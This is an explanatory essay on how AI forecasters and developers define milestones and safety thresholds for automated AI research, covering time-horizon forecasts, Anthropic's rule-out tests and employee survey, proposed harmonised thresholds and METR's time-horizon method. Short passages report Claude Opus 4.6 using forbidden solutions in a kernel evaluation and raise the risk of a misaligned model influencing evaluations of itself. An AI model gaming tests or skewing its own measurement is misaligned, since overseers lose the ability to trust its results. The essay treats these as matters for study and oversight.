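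The same post explains why forecasters can't take the threshold from human performance. A good programmer can write long programs as well as short ones, because people divide a large project into smaller ones and learn what they need along the way. A forecaster could set the threshold at a human lifespan, or at infinity, but the group finds neither very principled. METR had used one month, about 167 working hours, in its own extrapolation to economically transformative AI. It reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, and that Ngo's "1-month AGI" could found companies as well as develop software.

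Lifland puts more weight on a second method, which doesn't ask one horizon to cover every difference between tests and work. It starts when AI reaches roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. The forecasters then estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, separate that point from a superhuman coder:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch forecasters |
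|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, no supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate for month-long tasks but by far the longest total. They disagree with Lifland and Jurkovic mainly about the gaps that a time horizon doesn't measure. These gaps are also easier to argue about than a single figure of ten years, because a critic can accept one and reject another. But Lifland and Jurkovic admit that nobody has yet built benchmarks that could show when most of these gaps have closed.

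### Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one

In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because, he said, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. In the same update, he moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The lower requirement was only one cause of the earlier date. The group had also switched to a revised version of METR's tests, added results for three new models, and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although his requirement stayed at 125 years.

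Lifland's later comparison suggests that the cut from three years to one explains perhaps three to six months of the shift of roughly a year and a half. With a 4.5-month doubling time and Kokotajlo's other settings, raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 moves the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. That is 14 months for nearly seven doublings, or about two months each. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings. Because these come first, each should take longer than that average, but no longer than the four months at Kokotajlo's current rate.

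Kokotajlo can legitimately lower his threshold after a system does well, because the threshold is his estimate of an unknown quantity, the test horizon at which AI could replace a coding staff. If a model is more useful in practice than its horizon led him to expect, he has reason to think a shorter horizon will do. Lowering a safeguard or the bar for a public claim in this way would be cheating. Even for an estimate, he risks counting the same evidence twice, since a model's good test results already bring any fixed threshold closer. His reason, that the model was generally impressive, is too vague for readers to tell how far he has avoided this.

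Lifland attributes the gap between 1 year and 125 years mostly to two disagreements. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder doesn't need to be as reliable, and that the tasks it must take over are shorter. They differ on task length partly because they count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel.

The kind of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years to decades, as long as the results are easy to check and the work needs little originality. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Automating all research is harder than automating coding, and a 50% success rate is easier to reach than 80%. Even so, a one-year horizon on such tasks would be poor evidence that a company could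 do without its engineers.

### What if the doublings don't get easier?

The December 2025 model has a setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon gets. When one reader set all doublings to be equally hard, the forecast for the automated coder moved to 2042. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this setting alone could put the milestone anywhere from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right value.

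The group's main argument that doublings will get easier is that an AI's horizon will eventually be infinite. Kokotajlo interprets the horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. He expects AI will eventually be better than humans at coding tasks of every length, and on his interpretation its horizon will then be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential. Another argument is that someone who can plan and organise a one-month project needs to learn relatively little to manage a two-month one.

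One reader, a physicist, replied that AI can be superhuman with a finite time horizon. Chess programs, for example, are far better than people, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. Similarly, if a software engineer spends 10 years of a career writing software, then an AI that reliably completes 10-year tasks is already beyond any individual.

The AI Futures Project replied that an exponential trend with a lower required horizon was a reasonable view, and that users can choose the requirement in the model. This is also the best answer to the 2042 result. The website's default requirement was about 130 years, which was meant for a faster-than-exponential curve that heads to infinity. If the reader made growth exponential but kept that default, the run applied the threshold to a slower curve than it was meant for. Lowering the requirement to one year removes seven doublings. This brings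 the forecast forward by a little over three years at the 5.5-month doubling time the group then used, and by more if growth in computing power has slowed by then, as the model assumes.

That still leaves a date in the late 2030s. Kokotajlo's own exponential run, with his other settings unchanged, gave 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time was four months. Forecasters have to choose the required horizon and the shape of the curve together, and the data so far don't show which combination is right. Kokotajlo leaned against reading the faster growth since 2024 as the start of a superexponential trend. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought a likely cause was a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

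Kwa's alternative leaves out time horizon and reduces the model's 33 parameters to 8. He forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and his median for 99% is late 2032. He assumes that the share approaches 100% without reaching it, so he too has to choose a cut-off. In his model, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much progress as going from 90% to 99%. If his parameter for the slowness of automation is 2, which is within the range he considers likely, each of these steps takes about 100 times more effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency).

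### Replacing the horizon with a speed-up

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had written that its horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. The group added two other ways to place the milestone. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

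The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The group's full model puts the milestone at an uplift of 32, which would add less than four months. The two forecasters' time horizon requirements, by contrast, differed by a factor of 125.

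But much of the uncertainty has moved to the starting value, the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. It comes from a METR study that METR thinks underestimates the effect. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, but he suspects they overestimated. The same calculation gives 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

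A reader also pointed out a logical gap in the comments, since an uplift of 20 is not enough to pass the layoff test. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly and humans must do the rest, so engineers work 20 times as fast as before. Giving up AI would slow the company's coding to a twentieth of that pace, but laying off the engineers would stop it completely, because nobody could do the last 5%. The company would therefore keep the engineers.

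The full model avoids this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows a curve toward a ceiling above 100%, by default 105%, so AI can do all of them at some finite level of capability. The group chose this because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some tasks that humans always did better, which it finds unrealistic. That is sensible for the distant future, but the exact ceiling affects when AI becomes able to do the last tasks, and Kwa calls 105% somewhat arbitrary.

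All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its estimates, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings.

### From coding to superintelligence

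After the automated coder, the December 2025 model follows research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. These are the later milestones:

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | It can do all the coding, and its research taste is worth as much as that of a human staff in which everyone equals the best researcher. |
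| Superintelligent AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | It at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With three months' preparation and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. |
| Artificial superintelligence | It could automate the same share of jobs, at a level whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. |

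The group measures these leads in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If the best researcher is *t* standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher must be 3*t* above it. In a company with 100 researchers, the best is roughly one in a hundred, or 2.3 standard deviations above the median, so the threshold is about 7. With 1,000 researchers, the best is at about 3.1 and the threshold is 9.3, so a company could raise the threshold by more than two standard deviations just by hiring.

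For superintelligence, the group dealt with this problem by fixing the population. It compares the AI with an imaginary profession in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, has trained for the job. A level of 7 standard deviations corresponds to about one person in 800 billion, more people than have ever lived, so the group suggests imagining samples from parallel Earths. This gives "twice the gap" a definite meaning, but nobody could administer a test for it, and the group says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

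The time between the milestones depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves. When Lifland put his estimate of this rate into Kokotajlo's settings, the time from automated coder to superintelligence grew from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### Bundles of tests, professions and dismissals

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lists the tests a system must pass in its questions, so it doesn't need to convert a trend into a milestone. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another, with harder tests, about the first "general" AI.

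| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose it |
| Scores 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Averages 90% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject |
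| Reaches the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt |
| Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

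A single system has to meet every condition in its column. This prevents a system from qualifying on the basis of one narrow strength, but it also makes the date depend on the last condition to be met, which may have little to do with general ability.

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved later while systems were improving. The most likely reason is that, as systems got better at the skills, the forecast depended more on whether anyone would arrange the tests and how strictly Metaculus would read the wording. The Loebner contest no longer takes place. Models trained on much of the internet have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and their developers rarely publish enough about the training data for anyone to check. No company has much reason to prepare a leading model for an old Atari game under these rules. A forecaster could reasonably choose a later date while thinking that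 AI had become more capable.

The definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. DeepMind's "Expert" level uses the same percentile but only for "most" tasks. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only 80% of psychotherapists would fail to meet the institute's definition. The AI Futures Project's threshold of 95% of remote jobs would allow for that exception, although it requires the level of top experts in the rest. The institute's threshold is close to what people want to know about AI and work, and it won't go out of date as an Atari game can. But few occupations have a ranking that would show where the 90th percentile lies.

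Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. With a 25% slowdown, a year's worth of progress would take 16 months. She calls the 25% figure pretty arbitrary and says that a different percentage would make the milestone more or less extreme. She gave the milestone a 10% chance of being reached by the end of 2026.

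In a later post at Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She places the 25% line among three milestones that don't need a percentage:

- Adequacy: AI can make some progress without any humans, however slowly.
- Parity: removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans.
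- Supremacy: removing the humans would speed progress up.

The automated coder's layoff test requires parity in coding alone, while the 25% line lies somewhat beyond parity in AI research as a whole. Cotra expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within about a year, because AI at parity would amount to millions of extra researchers. If she is right, choosing 10% instead of 25% would change the date by only months, but if progress slows after parity, it could change the date by years.

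Cotra also doubts that anyone will notice adequacy when it first arrives. To observe it, a company would have to hand its research over to AI that could barely do the work, and she expects no one to bother.

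## How do AI developers choose their thresholds?

Kokotajlo could lower his required horizon after one impressive model because nobody had to act on his number. An AI developer's threshold is part of a published safety policy, which requires the company to add safeguards when a model crosses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on capabilities and safety released with the model, explains that AI that can do this could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk stop working.

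### What the three policies measure

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording of the three policies.

| Policy | Condition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI progress runs at double the expected rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
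| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time, sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model has helped to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has sped up substantially | Historical rates |

All three conditions concern the pace of progress, but only two contain a number. Google DeepMind does not define "substantially", so someone would have to decide whether a 50% acceleration counts. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. It describes four weeks as a fifth of the time that step originally took, which implies about 20 weeks.

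Anthropic's doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, which is a larger gain than it sounds. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress.

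The choice of two and five is harder to explain. Anterola and colleagues find that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Anthropic says there is no "bright line" at which automated research becomes concerning, though it believes the risks would be very high by default at the top level of its scale.

### From a job to a 100-fold speed-up

Anthropic used to define its threshold in terms of a job. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. To check this before release, Anthropic used rule-out tests, which are based on the kinds of task an entry-level researcher can do. A model that fails at these tasks can't replace the researcher. Anthropic gave each task a cut-off, often taken from an expert's solution, and estimated how many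 hours of human work that represents.

| Task | Cut-off | Estimated human work | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, the low-level code that does a model's arithmetic | 100 times faster | Between 1 and 8 hours | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Forecast a time series, medium version | Error below 5.8 | 8 hours | 5.76 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.86 |
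| Build a harness that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | Score above 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 4 to 8 hours | 34 times |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score above 12 | 4 hours | About 21 and 22 in two versions |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% of tests | 40 hours | 65.8% |

The longest of these tasks represents one working week. A model could pass them all and still be unable to manage a three-month research project, so the tests are informative only when a model fails. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic's summary lists forecasting as the only exception, but the compiler score was also below its cut-off.

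A second group of tests used scaled-down versions of real research projects. Anthropic set the cut-off at 0.6. It could be confident that a model scoring below this was under the capability threshold, and it said that higher scores would need closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 described it as noteworthy that the model "just barely" reached the cut-offs. A score just above the cut-off is weaker evidence of ability than a much higher one, but it doesn't give Anthropic the same confidence that the model is under the threshold as a score below 0.6 would.

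Opus 4.6 did not pass the test for an easier stage, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It solved an average of 21.2 of 45 difficult SWE-bench Verified problems and needed more than 22.5 to pass. Faulty problems like those OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. Anthropic had already met its policy's requirements for that stage.

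#### The 427-fold result

The most striking score came from the kernel task, where the formal cut-off was a 100-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6's best result was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with about 1 hour of human work, 200-fold with 8 hours and 300-fold with 40 hours. Elsewhere in the same card, it compares the 427-fold result with the 300-fold level instead of the formal cut-off.

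The model passed with either harness, but the result seemed to represent a little less than a day's work with one and more than a week's with the other. The conversion into hours also exaggerates differences near the top of the scale. Raising the speed-up from 4-fold to 200-fold, a factor of 50, multiplies the estimated hours by 8, while raising it from 200-fold to 300-fold, a factor of only 1.5, multiplies them by 5.

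Anthropic took the result as a sign that the available tools were limiting performance more than the model itself was. Some doubt also remains about how the model got its speed-ups, because an automated check by Claude found that Opus 4.6 had consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel evaluation. Anthropic does not link this finding to the 427-fold run, and says the problems it found don't affect its overall picture of the model.

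### The survey of sixteen employees

Since most of the tests could no longer rule anything out, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on the harness and tools would more likely than not turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic's summary, none of the 16 believed it would.

At first, 11 of the 16 respondents thought a replacement was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection,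 so the number who held that view fell from five to zero.

Anthropic reasonably asked the five who said yes about their contradictory answers, but it describes no similar check on the eleven who said no. If some people could misread the question as easier than it was, others could have misread it as harder, for instance by thinking of a senior colleague's job. A follow-up with only the five could not find a mistaken no, which is more dangerous in a safeguard than a mistaken yes.

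Anthropic also set no cut-off for the survey in advance, although it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers across most fields. It had judged Opus 4.5 by a rule that kept a model below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their speed-up at less than threefold. By that rule, the first answers about Opus 4.6 would probably have kept it below the threshold too. But if five of sixteen colleagues think a model can replace a junior researcher, that is substantial evidence that the threshold is close, even if most disagree.

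The choice of respondents also matters. The 18 people in the Opus 4.5 survey were among the model's heaviest users, and none of them thought it could fully automate the role. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles. Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. The 16 Opus 4.6 respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 152% on average, with a median of 100% and a range of 30% to 700%.

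Anthropic had better evidence from its own operations, where Opus 4.6 failed at a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It therefore couldn't fully automate that researcher's job, at least with the harness it had. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's forecast about the next three months.

#### Why judgment instead of fixed cut-offs?

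Anthropic's main reason is that short tasks no longer measure what the models lack. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic predicts that AI will soon solve every well-defined, short task that human experts can, and that its remaining weaknesses will be in much longer work and in collaboration with people and organisations. Anthropic may build longer tests, but it expects to depend more on expert judgment, as it already does in assessing biological risks. It also thinks that measuring AI's effect on its own research could be cheaper and more accurate than building a fixed set of tasks.

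This is a good argument for studying real work, since the threshold is about real work, but a weaker one for relying on opinions. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test, but not the impressions of 16 employees of the company that wants to release it.

Anthropic's most useful response was to make less depend on judging whether a model had crossed the threshold. In November 2025 it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Such a report identifies the harm a model with misaligned goals could do and explains how the company limits it. The policy would have required this once a model crossed the threshold, so writing the report early keeps the safeguard in place even if Anthropic misjudges the model. This works well when the safeguard is a document, but it would be harder with one that delays a release or costs a lot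 of money.

### METR's review

Anthropic also let outsiders see some of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the risks of all the company's models together. METR used the Risk Report, the Opus 4.6 card, early results from the MirrorCode coding benchmark and its own impressions of the model in public use. It also had time horizon estimates for many Claude models, including Opus 4.6, which it had not made for this review.

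Anthropic also gave METR a nonpublic document that included an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. Public benchmarks provide little information about that acceleration, so METR could judge it better than readers of the system card could. However, Anthropic selected the internal results, and readers can't check them. Because METR relied on the developer's own measurements, its review falls short of outside certification.

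### What changed with Claude Opus 5

By July 2026 the threshold had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives two ways for a model to cross it. The first is for the model to fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to accelerate dramatically, for reasons probably related to automated research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of that pace that it can attribute to AI.

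Replacing the entire research staff is much harder than replacing one junior member. In February, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that near-future models could, with high probability, cross the old threshold. Its case for Opus 5 rests largely on the finding that the model isn't close to substituting for its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". That doesn't settle whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The promise of sabotage risk reports makes the change in threshold matter less in practice, but readers may never learn when a model crossed the old one.

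The rule-out tests no longer affect the decision. Opus 5 fell short of the highest human cut-offs on only two tasks, the compiler and the hard version of forecasting. The older Opus 4.7 had passed that forecasting task, with an error of 4.78 compared with 5.68 for Opus 5. If failing any one task were enough to place a model below the threshold, Opus 5 would have been cleared for failing a task that its predecessor passed. On the kernel task, Opus 5 reached a 449-fold speedup with the standard harness, more than Opus 4.6 achieved with the experimental one.

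Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3), nominally Anthropic's highest score so far, but its lead over Mythos 5's 161.3 is too small to be meaningful. Both models are above the trend line that Anthropic fitted to its earlier models. Anthropic sees no change in slope beyond the one it observed with Claude Mythos Preview in April, though it calls the picture inconclusive.

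Anthropic's other evidence is a set of internal measures, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. They show a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering and less in research judgment, but not a sustained doubling caused by AI. The cause matters because a company could also speed up by buying more computing power or hiring more people. If the overall pace did double, whether the threshold was met would depend on how much of the speedup Anthropic attributed to AI, and outsiders have little information to check that.

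### Two milestones from September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure of how much research its own AI was doing. Neither measure is a policy threshold, so neither triggers a safeguard.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This fits the definition, which allows for human direction, but it means that success on a long task often shows what the system and a person can do together. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by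 March 2028, would need a definition that separates the system's contribution from the person's.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The Opus 4.6 card had described a similar problem, in which engineers used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. A misaligned model in that position could influence the measurement of its own abilities, though Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

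The index also measures something different from the policy's doubling. Suppose that 26% means 26% of the effort, that Claude does its share instantly, and that people work on the other 74% exactly as before. Research then takes 74% of the original time, so it goes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On these assumptions, Claude's share would have to reach 50% for research to go twice as fast. The index could understate the acceleration, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead and may do work that nobody would otherwise have done. It could also overstate the acceleration, because the work Claude leads takes time to do and supervise.

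### A threshold based on a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues want a threshold that outsiders can check and that all three companies could accept. They propose that a model crosses the line when AI progress runs at five times its earlier pace for at least three months. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure capability with an index such as Epoch's, which can take in harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.
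2. Calculate the company's normal rate of progress over a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period kept moving forward, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and no break might ever appear.
3. Compare the company's latest leading model with one that is at least three months older. Divide the gain in points by the time between the releases, then divide the result by the normal rate. A ratio of 5 or more crosses the threshold.

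By one calculation, the factor of five in OpenAI's policy can be equivalent to Anthropic's doubling. A company that runs at double speed for a year makes (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress, and one that runs at five times the normal speed for three months makes (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. This assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies use the same baseline. If "several" means six, OpenAI's condition requires 24 months of extra progress.

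The two conditions cover different cases even when the totals match. A company that ran at four times its normal speed for a year would make 36 months of extra progress and easily meet Anthropic's condition, but it would never reach a ratio of 5. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose the later trigger, as a minimum that every company has already implicitly accepted.

#### Testing the proposal

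Anterola and colleagues apply their procedure to Claude Mythos Preview. They read its score from Anthropic's system card as 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. They take the normal rate from the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic also gained 16 points, or 16.4 points a year. The recent rate is about 2.7 times the normal one, so the model doesn't cross the threshold.

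This verdict is fairly robust. R&D World reports a later score of 158.3 for Mythos Preview, which would lower the ratio to 2.2 if the other scores stayed the same. If the true gain over Opus 4.5 were 24 points instead of 16, the ratio would still be only 4.0. The normal rate would have to be about half as high for the model to cross the threshold.

But 2.7 is well above the factor of two in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic can still say that its threshold was not crossed, because the threshold also requires the acceleration to be sustained and caused by AI. On speed alone, the harmonised threshold would allow much faster progress than Anthropic's does. The proposal doesn't establish what caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues respond that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever caused it, since it also brings other dangerous capabilities sooner.

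The Opus 5 card has the figures needed to apply the same rule again. Opus 5 came out 108 days after Mythos Preview and scored 162.1, which is 1.1 points above Mythos Preview's first score and 3.8 above its later one. The ratio is about 0.2 or 0.8, respectively. Anthropic recalculates the whole index with each update, so comparisons between cards are only rough. Still, the measured pace fell from nearly three times normal to below normal within four months. Over the eight months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, it averaged about 1.6 times normal.

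These swings arise because companies release models in steps. A longer comparison period would smooth them out, but it would also take longer to detect a real acceleration. The threshold already detects acceleration late, because the model that crosses it was improved by research done before it existed and can speed up only the research that follows. Anterola and colleagues consider this a reason for companies to accept the threshold as a minimum. But it is a serious weakness in a safeguard, because by the time the threshold is crossed, the company has made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months.

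A company could also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. With the normal rate used for Anthropic, a gain of 21 points in 91 days gives a ratio of 5.1, which crosses the threshold. If the company releases the same model two weeks later, the ratio is 4.5, which stays below it. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date a model from when it becomes available inside the company, but companies don't always publish that date, so they suggest that outside auditors may have to measure models before release.

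## What success rate counts as being able to do a task?

A threshold on task length is incomplete without a success rate, because AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer rather than failing only beyond a certain length. In late 2025 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but at only 27 minutes for 80%. The model would therefore meet a one-hour milestone if the required success rate were 50%, but not if it were 80%.

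### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of four files. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The method has four steps:

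1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where nobody has a successful time, researchers estimate the length.
2. The AI system attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the researchers set a cut-off based on human performance.
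3. The researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has this formula:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A smaller β means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

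AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a system works alone for four hours.

### Why 50%?

Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. Around the 50% horizon, a system has many successes and many failures, so a few odd results change the estimate little. An estimate of the 99% horizon would depend on a handful of failures. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, of which a system at 99% would fail only three. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

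The choice of success rate also makes little difference to the measured trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. At that pace and with a fivefold gap, systems would reach a given task length at 80% success about 16 months after reaching it at 50%, a delay forecasters can allow for.

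The delay matters more to someone who wants to hand over the work. METR says tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. A programmer who can check a result in a minute can use a system that fails half the time, because she can throw the failures away. If checking takes as long as doing the work herself, the system saves her no time.

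How much retrying helps depends on how a 50% success rate is spread across tasks. If a system has an even chance on every attempt at every task, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, five attempts are no better than one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was somewhere in between. According to METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

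This pattern is common in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that a model's repeated runs of a task all have the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A 50% success rate therefore reflects how many tasks a system can do more than how often it succeeds at any one of them. A user who knew in advance which tasks the system can do would get much better reliability than 50%, but a time horizon doesn't help her identify those tasks.

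### Estimating a 99% horizon

Ord proposes a simple way to calculate horizons at higher success rates. Suppose that a system has the same chance of failing during every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

A system that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.322. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

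The alternative is to put METR's two figures, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, into the logistic formula. This gives β = ln(4) ÷ ln(289/27), or about 0.585. The formula can then be used to calculate the horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Constant rate of failure | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
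| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

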